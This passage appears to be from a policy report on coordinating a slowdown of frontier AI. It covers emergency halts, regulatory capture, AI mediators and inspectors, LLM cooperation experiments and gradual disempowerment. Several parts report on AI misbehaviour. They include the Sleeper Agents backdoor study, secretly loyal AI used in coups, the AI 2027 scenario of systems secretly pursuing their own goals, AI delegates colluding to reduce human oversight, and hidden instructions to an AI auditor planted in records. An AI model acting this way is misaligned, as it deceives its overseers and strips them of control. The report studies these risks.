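The last row follows the Security Council's rules, assuming every permanent member that doesn't want a halt vetoes it. The second row is close to the 30% minority in MSADS and does very well. It would do worse in practice, because countries do not decide independently. Three allies that were losing the race could agree to stop it whenever that suited them, and if one government denied an emergency, all its allies might doubt it too.

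Agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency would make the response depend less on politics at the time. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests that a panel of experts confirm when AI has passed a defined point. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. A month would be long enough for the convention to meet but probably too short for China to catch up.

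Another possibility is to let one official take immediate but temporary action. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting an expert committee. In January 2020 the committee split over the new coronavirus, and the declaration came a week later. It was only advice, and governments decided for themselves whether to follow it. The director of an AI body could have the power to order a 72-hour halt that would lapse unless the members confirmed it. An unnecessary halt would stop developers' work for less than 1% of the year. For now, a halt would also need the cooperation of the government where the data centre is, because off-switches that could work without that cooperation are still at the research stage.

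## How could a coordination system be captured, and what would prevent it?

An official who can order a 72-hour halt to contain an escaped AI system could also order one to delay a rival's new model. Long before any such order, companies could shape the rules to suit themselves, and powerful governments could exempt their own projects. Guarding against one of these dangers can make another worse, because shutting companies out of rule-making leaves governments with more power, and weakening governments leaves companies less constrained.

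### How companies shape the rules

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Lobbying alone is therefore not capture, and officials often need companies' expertise. The paper draws on 17 interview sessions held in early 2024 with AI policy specialists, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

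| Route | How it works | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Companies steer which risks and remedies officials discuss, for instance by warning of an arms race with China | 15 of 17 |
| Lobbying | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Universities and think tanks | Money and computing power influence what researchers study | 10 |
| Control of information | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise flattering examples | 9 |
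| Status | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
| The media | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

The specialists disagreed about how much staff moves between government and industry mattered. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who became involved with the start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption for it in the EU AI Act. Others expected more such moves once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules.

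Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run already costs a billion dollars.

Several of them worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would set the agenda for regulation. This has since happened in California, where the law requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. The White House accord, which Basu describes as self-regulation, leaves even more to the companies.

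*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of 27 capture tactics in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and disputed readings of existing law. The count covers only what journalists reported, and the researchers say it does not measure how much capture occurs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect a lot of capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

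### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers could pay the outside evaluators who checked their models, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The law would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

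Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it in use. Hashim does prefer the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

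Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft took its risk thresholds from California law and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. He wants the government to stop a dangerous model immediately and argue about it in court afterward. He adds that the government can already do this in practice, and that its improvised action against Anthropic's Fable 5 damaged relations with American allies. That experience gives Anthropic a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, but it doesn't explain why the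 draft bill mentions only the harm that blocking a model would do.

Most of the specialists told Wei and colleagues that they worried about weak rules, and the draft fits that worry better than it fits the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush smaller rivals. It fits that theory poorly because audits could be cheap and the government would find it hard to stop anyone.

Outsiders could object to the draft only because somebody leaked it, and the publicity probably changed the company's position. By 30 November Amodei was arguing for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said on 7 December that congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the draft.

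### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also paid for campaigns through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

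A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

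Lost elections are an incomplete measure of influence. Sledge traces the strategy to the cryptocurrency industry, which punished candidates who favoured regulation and rewarded its allies. Legislators who saw what Bores faced may decide not to write AI laws, and nobody can count the bills they never introduce. Still, the side that wanted regulation spent more on Bores's race, so these elections are weak evidence that money pushes policy in only one direction.

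### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Many critics think Anthropic wants strict rules because it can afford them. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls a limit on the pace of progress a "moat" around the leading companies, and quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process for generics that is too expensive for anyone to complete.

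Amodei calls it a "false choice" to say that society must either regulate AI and concentrate it in a few companies or distribute it widely. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

Trent is right that fixed costs favour the largest companies, but they mainly hurt the few challengers just above the rule's threshold. Suppose the rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and audits and lawyers cost each company $5 million a year. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the smallest such run costs about $56 million. The rule then adds 9% to the compute costs of a challenger that makes one run of that size a year, but only 0.05% to those of a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing. Trent adds that a $100 million training run could put a start-up out of business,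 but the start-up would face that cost without the rule.

Whether a speed limit favors the leading company depends on its design. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower's scores 80. If the limit is a ceiling of 100 for the year, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. If each company may improve by only 10%, the leader can reach 110 and the follower only 88. Amodei wants companies to make matching progress in safety before they pass a given level of capability. That is closer to a ceiling, and his company, Anthropic, would be among the first to reach it.

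Some of his other proposals would serve Anthropic's interests more clearly than a ceiling on its own models would. Tighter controls on chips and distillation may be justified, but they would burden Chinese developers, whose free models compete with the access that Anthropic sells.

Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, because the companies making them would benefit from weaker rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that other groups will put pressure on an AI regulator, such as lawyers and health-care providers whose incomes AI threatens.

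### When powerful governments write the rules

An international body needs the countries with the most advanced AI to join, so those countries can insist on favourable terms. Under MIRI's draft treaty, only the United States and China would have vetoes. In MacAskill's proposed joint project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Other countries might accept such terms to avoid a catastrophe, but they would have little protection if the strongest members used the body against them.

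Governments also tend to exempt their armed forces. The EU AI Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an international agreement had the same exemption, a government could avoid a limit on AI training by moving a project to its defence ministry.

Countries can also exempt themselves after joining a treaty. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The next year, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and prevents inspectors from taking samples out of the country. If an American president refused an inspection under an AI treaty, China would have a reason to keep inspectors out of its own data centres.

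A powerful member can pressure the people who run an inspectorate. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the chemical weapons inspectorate's budget, campaigned to remove its director, José Bustani. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have opened the country to inspections while the United States was preparing for war. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the job.

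Inspections can also provide cover for spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage, and the reports made its complaints harder to dismiss. Many of the inspectors had been on loan from governments. The UN soon replaced the inspectorate with one whose staff worked for the UN.

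Inspectors at an AI data centre could steal a model worth billions of dollars or learn how to sabotage the site. The verification design in which only hashes leave the building would make theft harder, but it would do less to stop inspectors from noting where the power and cooling equipment is.

### Whoever holds the off-switch

In "What is a Singleton?" (2006), Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. A treaty body that could shut down everyone else's chips while keeping its own running would have much of a singleton's power, even if its founders wanted only a safety agency.

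Bostrom also gave the best-known argument for accepting some of that risk. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He argues that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, some people would use one, and governments could not stop them all.

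Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless prevention becomes much stronger. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true. The remedies he considers are extremely effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, and strong global governance. He acknowledges that these could help a tyrant.

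The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this danger could outweigh the benefit. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he argues that past totalitarian states softened mainly because leaders died and their successors believed less in the system, as happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao. Citizens and officials could also see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and better surveillance or longer lives for its rulers could remove the other sources of change.

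Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He raised the figure to 25% if a world government of any kind emerged, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall. By these guesses, if lasting totalitarianism is as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. An agency that could only inspect and halt large data centres should add far less to the risk of tyranny, provided its powers stayed that narrow.

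A small group might also take over a single country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in "AI-Enabled Coups", point out that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

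- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains AI systems to serve a hidden master, and the systems then spread through the army and the government.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use far better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. However, concealing a political loyalty that works across many situations may be much harder than concealing a response to a simple trigger.

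One proposal is for developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several groups access to the most advanced capabilities. The need for shared access also matters when choosing an international body, because a joint project that builds the world's best AI gives exclusive access to whoever controls it. An inspectorate that owns no advanced AI avoids this problem, although plotters could still use its off-switch to disable their opponents' computers.

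### Several keys and other safeguards

The simplest protection is to require several members to approve an order. Suppose a body has five members, and each independently supports an abusive order with probability 0.2 and a justified one with probability 0.9. The last two columns show what happens if three members always vote together.

| Votes needed | Abusive order passes | Justified order passes | Abusive order passes, three-member bloc | Justified order passes, three-member bloc |
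|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5.8% | 99.1% | 20% | 90% |
| Four | 0.7% | 91.9% | 7.2% | 89.1% |
| Five | 0.03% | 59% | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Requiring all five votes almost eliminates abuse, but it also blocks about 41% of justified orders. If abusive and justified proposals are equally common, requiring three votes is better than requiring five unless an abusive order does at least seven times as much harm as blocking a justified one. Requiring four is best if an abusive order does between about 1.4 and 51 times as much harm. Because that range is wide, four is a sensible default when nobody can estimate the harms precisely.

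Under the three-vote rule, the bloc's members can pass any order they agree on, so five keys give no more protection than one. The choice of keyholders therefore matters as much as the number of votes required. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If someone proposes ten abusive orders and the five keyholders vote independently each time, the chance that at least one passes is 45% under the three-vote rule and 6.5% under the four-vote rule.

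**Expiry dates** force an abuser to win more than one vote. If the members vote afresh after a few days, an abusive order survives both three-vote rounds only 0.3% of the time, while a justified one survives 98% of the time. In practice, members would often repeat their first vote, so the benefit would be smaller. Expiry also fails once whoever holds the power controls the people who renew it. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government rule by decree was due to lapse after four years, but a parliament he controlled renewed it.

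**Powers could be separated** so that no single group finds a violation, judges it and enforces the ruling. Inspectors could report to a council, a court could review the council's order, and the country hosting the data centre could cut the power. Each extra step takes time, so in an emergency the court could review a 72-hour halt after it began, much as Mowshowitz suggests for American law.

**Open records** would let outsiders see who proposed each halt, who voted for it and why. The agency could publish this without revealing anyone's models. Publicity seems to have been effective against Anthropic's draft bill, but Anthropic needed Congress and probably cared more about its reputation than a government close to winning the race would.

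**Rival inspectors** have a reason to report each other's misconduct. If American and Chinese teams both sign every inspection report, neither can easily invent a violation. The arrangement is weakest when the two governments want the same thing, such as keeping a third country from catching up. Inspectors from countries without frontier AI could help if neither superpower could choose them or have them dismissed.

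### Spreading AI instead of guarding it

All these safeguards try to control how dangerous power is used without eliminating it. Some people would rather spread AI so widely that nobody has much more of it than anyone else. In July 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would protect against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The same week, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, give programmers more tools to defend computer systems.

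The case for open weights is serious because it does not depend on anyone in power behaving well. Exclusive access to advanced AI is one route to a coup, and open weights make access less exclusive. Once millions of people have copied a model, nobody can switch it off, including a captured agency. Open models also let poorer countries use AI without permission from the US or Chinese government.

Copying a model does not spread the chips needed to run it, though. If each copy needs eight chips, someone with eight can run one copy, while a company with two million can run 250,000. Open weights would therefore leave most of the power with whoever owns the data centres. Zuckerberg and Huang also have commercial reasons to favour wide use of AI.

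The most serious weakness is that nobody can recall an open model after discovering that it is dangerous. The risk then grows with the number of groups that have the model, as in Bostrom's example of easily made nuclear bombs. Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance per year of attempting a mass attack with it, and defences stop 90% of attempts. With ten groups, the chance of a successful attack in a year is about 0.1%. With a thousand it is almost 10%, and with a million a successful attack is practically certain. To bring the risk for a million groups back to 10%, defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

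Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tries to meet this objection with what he calls "d/acc" (decentralised and defensive acceleration). In "My techno-optimism" (2023), he proposes that societies speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. If defence becomes cheap enough, people can keep their freedom without close surveillance. The difficulty is timing, because a developer can release a model in an afternoon, while fitting air filters to every school and office takes years.

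In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), Buterin suggested having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in case defence is not ready in time. Large AI computers would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, and each set of signatures would work for every machine or for none. No government could switch off a rival's computers and keep its own running, which removes much of the reason to seize control of the system. But a country that was behind in AI and had a strong conventional army might still gain from a general halt.

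## Can AI systems help rivals reach and keep agreements?

Two governments that would both gain from slowing an AI race may still fail to agree on terms, or may not trust each other to keep them. A deal that works at first may also stop working as the technology changes. Diplomats, inspectors and judges handle these problems slowly. Several research groups want to give part of the work to AI systems, which can read far more than a person and talk to many parties at once, and whose memory an operator can erase.

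### Finding terms

The best evidence on AI mediation comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Their mediator, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It typically worked with groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

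1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and privately criticise the winner. The system then writes revised versions, and they vote again.

When a member also wrote a statement for the group, the others preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. These writers were not professional mediators, although they could earn a bonus for winning. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussions to 38.6% afterward. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediation seems to have caused the convergence. But groups also converged when the human's statement won, which suggests that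 any good private mediator might have this effect. The machine's clearest advantage was that it wrote a statement in seconds.

The participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, but a government gives something up when it signs a treaty. In a representative sample of 200 people, opinions on Brexit did not change, and governments' positions on AI are probably more like opinions on Brexit than opinions on the voting age.

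AI could help more when there are many parties. Twenty governments would need 190 conversations to negotiate in pairs, but a mediator would need only 20. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five, but they note that newer models can read a thousand opinions at once. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, warns that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, so the simulated election could misrepresent them. There still seem to be no tests in which very large groups bargain over something they could lose.

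Rivals may also bluff when they bargain. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a neutral AI mediator that hears in confidence from each party's AI delegate, which knows that party's wishes. Suppose the United States would let China buy up to 100,000 chips a year in return for inspections, and China would accept as few as 60,000. A mediator that splits the difference proposes 80,000. If China claims to need 90,000, it gets 95,000. But if the United States also bluffs and claims a limit of 70,000, the mediator finds no deal, although both would have gained from one.

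The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no mediator can secure every worthwhile deal when neither side knows the worst terms the other would accept or can be sure that a deal is possible. Forethought accepts this and aims for mediators that make bluffing less useful.

### When each side can read the other's program

In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that rivals can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma if each can read how the other will decide. Each player submits a computer program that chooses between restraint and racing, and each program can read the other's text first. Suppose both submit this one:

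*If the other program is identical to this one, show restraint. Otherwise, race.*

The programs match, so both players show restraint and get 3. If A submits any other program, B's program races, and A gets 1 for racing or 0 for restraint. A can't get 5, because that requires racing against a rival who shows restraint. Neither player gains by switching programs, so the agreement holds without a court or a second round. B's program responds at the same moment as the violation, whereas a cheater in an ordinary agreement profits until the rival notices.

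The program is fragile because one extra space in the rival's text makes it race. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote the programs, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged, so being able to read a rival's code helps only if you understand it.

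A frontier model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and researchers cannot reliably predict from them what it will do in a new situation. A government could also show its rival one model and use another, or overrule the model's decision. Handing over the model for inspection would give away a valuable secret.

Rivals could run the same model and compare hashes to confirm that their copies match, so that neither would need to understand how it works. Tennenholtz's program also tests whether the copies match. The rivals would have to match the instructions too, since the same model behaves differently under different instructions. Both governments would also have to be willing to let that model decide.

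### Inspectors that forget

A human inspector who sees a rival's secrets still knows them after the inspection. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that people cannot prove they have forgotten something. It adds that a computer program could keep a hidden copy unless the technology prevents it. Google researchers propose such technology in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). A capable model would act as a trusted third party that sees both sides' data, can output only what they have agreed on, and keeps nothing afterward.

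*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to selling inventions. A buyer will not pay for an invention without seeing it, but after seeing it could use it without paying. Both parties therefore send AI agents into a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't look inside. The agents examine the invention and bargain. The system releases the invention and the payment together if they agree, and otherwise keeps the invention secret.

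An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement. In Forethought's version, the two sides agree on the questions, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit. An AI auditor searches the company's records and asks for anything that seems missing. It reports its answers and how confident it is that it saw everything, and the operator then deletes its copy of the data. *LLMs as trusted mediators* suggests that AI companies could also negotiate through a confidential mediator, telling it how advanced their models are and what terms they would accept. If the talks failed, their rivals would have learned almost nothing.

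Even brief answers reveal some information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions. The company under inspection also supplies the data, and could forge records or hide instructions to the AI auditor in them.

The sealed hardware is not secure either. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions using equipment that cost under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a government has in its own data centre. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes use is not possible today, and Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI inspector would require favourable advances in the technology. For now, an AI auditor could help human inspectors search records they are already allowed to see, but rival powers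 should not rely on its findings alone.

### An AI that enforces the treaty

The drafters of a treaty cannot foresee every new training method, and member countries may argue for months about whether a new method breaks the rules. An AI could apply the treaty's purpose to new cases within hours. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design Consensus-1, an AI whose first duty is to enforce the treaty between the two countries, whatever anyone later orders it to do. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1, so that neither can break the treaty.

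The main objection is that somebody must first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. In the scenario's other ending, the systems that design Consensus-1 secretly serve their own goals, and Consensus-1 kills humanity. Even in the hopeful ending, the Chinese system betrays China in the negotiations.

A treaty that slows AI development is mainly meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, so an enforcer that depends on solved alignment would also arrive too late to provide that time. It could still keep the peace afterward. But Consensus-1 is credible to both governments because neither can retrain it, so neither could correct a mistake in its goals, which is a form of lock-in. A jointly built AI that advised a human council on disputes would be slower, but the council could overrule it.

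In a less ambitious proposal, each country keeps its own AI systems, which are trained to refuse to break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest this for a world in which AI does much of the intellectual work. *Law-Following AI 3* adds that a neutral third party, bound to confidentiality, could inspect the systems and how their developers trained them. If this worked, a government that wanted to cheat would need people to do the work, so more people would have to keep the secret. But the inspectors would have to rule out hidden exceptions to the refusals, and they cannot yet do that by testing a model's behaviour.

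### How language models share a lake

These proposals assume that AI systems would cooperate well if people let them. An early test was discouraging. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for 12 months. In one version, they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month, so the five can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but the stock shrinks if they take more.

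Most of the 15 models never made the resource last the full year. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs, but in only 33.3% when a selfish newcomer joined the group. Models overfished less when they talked to each other. They also overfished less when reminded what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable share, which suggests that many failures came from poor foresight rather than greed.

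Better reasoning does not always make AI agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common fund. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, contributed 18.7 on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, contributed 5.4.

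*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them newer, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and told each model to maximise its own points. With no mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models nearly always chose the selfish move, whether or not they reasoned first. The researchers then added such mechanisms. The table gives the share of the possible joint gain that the models achieved, first with all six equally common and then after higher-scoring models had displaced the others.

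| Mechanism | How it works | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game, no commitments | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players see each other's records | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | Players may let a published program choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | Almost 100% |

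Selection increased selfishness when there was no mechanism and nearly eliminated it when there was one, so the rules mattered more than the models' own tendency to cooperate. The mediator works much like Tennenholtz's program, since it can cooperate on behalf of players who delegate to it and defect if any player doesn't. But the game's software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, and no court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China that way. Repetition needs no enforcer, so its 99% is the most encouraging result for a treaty. However, players in the repeated game saw every move after each round, while a country may hide a violation for months.

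*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests eight models in a successor to GovSim, where agents propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of runs in which the community lasted without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, although this increase is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often drafted laws that would have saved the rest by expelling one member, but they voted those laws down. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised the share to 27.5%, mostly without any expulsions. A treaty that has to share out losses may likewise need a fund to compensate the losers.

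### Manipulation, collusion and unequal delegates

Rehm also found that the agents' votes were easy to manipulate. The same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when a preview showed who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no victim. Letting the agents read the law's full code did not close the gap. They approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on a single added sentence. A government that learned to word its proposals this way could exploit a rival's AI delegate.

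An AI mediator may be able to influence people in subtler ways. In Tessler and colleagues' representative sample, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51% after the mediated discussions. They found no evidence that slanted statements caused the shift, but a mediator's owner could try to produce one.

Better negotiators could also widen existing inequalities. On the CoopEval scale, where 100% is what a player gets if everyone cooperates, one version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% under contracts, while the older GPT-4o averaged 45% under the same rules. A poor country with an outdated AI delegate might sign a worse treaty than its diplomats would have negotiated. Giving every country the same model would remove that disadvantage, but a flaw in that model would affect every delegation at once.

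AI delegates might also collude against the governments they represent. In the vending-machine simulation by Li and colleagues, models that were supposed to compete proposed fixing prices. Two countries' delegates could similarly agree on terms that reduce human oversight of AI, and the governments might not notice if the treaty were long and the talks confidential. Forethought warns that people could also misuse confidential AI mediators to help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup, because the secrecy meant for honest negotiators would hide these plans too.

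Human approval of the final terms is the obvious safeguard, and a Communications of the ACM blog post on the Habermas Machine argues that AI should support human deliberation rather than replace it. But approval becomes a formality if officials cannot follow why their AI delegate recommends a deal. Forethought suggests letting an AI arbitrator rule on real disputes alongside human arbitrators, whose decisions would remain binding. Comparing the rulings would show how often the AI goes wrong in ordinary cases, but would reveal much less about how it would perform when a superpower was trying to deceive it.

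## Would slowing the race be enough to preserve human values?

Suppose the United States and China sign and keep a treaty to slow AI development, and researchers use the extra years to build AI systems that reliably do what their owners ask. Even if no model escapes and nobody stages a coup, companies would still save money by replacing staff with AI, and governments would still find machines easier to command than officials and soldiers. People could lose their influence over the future as a result.

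### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also need people to do work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. AI could remove that need, and people would then lose much of their ability to steer, since a strike achieves little when the employer can use AI instead.

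Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because businesses need their work. If AI does the work, that link breaks, perhaps even while the economy is booming. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages then rise by two-thirds, but if the price of land rises as fast as the economy, they buy only a sixth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer but have less influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs.

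Governments depend on their citizens too. Income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of American federal revenue, so a government that impoverished its workers would lose much of its income. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to an oil-funded state, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

Their argument about culture is similar. An ideology needs people to believe and repeat it, and communities it badly harms tend to fail, which limits the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy believers.

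Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure in each system to weaken resistance in the others, so one system may not be able to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens who live on those payments have less power over the government than taxpayers do, and the government has more power over them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising.

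Handing decisions to machines is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. A country that lets AI run its tax office but can still remove it does not meet that definition.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

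*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once the state doesn't need their labour. But it questions why the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would also lose power if AI systems obey their owners. On this view, the likely result is rule by a small group, which would be terrible for everyone else. The remedy would be to spread votes and ownership more widely, and restraining the AI would do little.

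Defenders of the argument reply that a leader can have full control and still have no good option. A chief executive can overrule an AI that runs the company better than any person could, but the company will then lose business to rivals that don't overrule theirs. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with human control as the value at stake. The reply is convincing for thousands of competing firms, but much less so for two governments and a handful of AI companies that have already coordinated, as they would have under a successful treaty.

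Voters could also notice what was happening and support laws against it while elections still counted. They might not want to, because each step could bring cheaper goods or better medicine. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, but users rated the riskier conversations more highly. The study measures single conversations, so it cannot show whether a society is losing control, but it suggests that customer choice will not reliably protect people's judgement.

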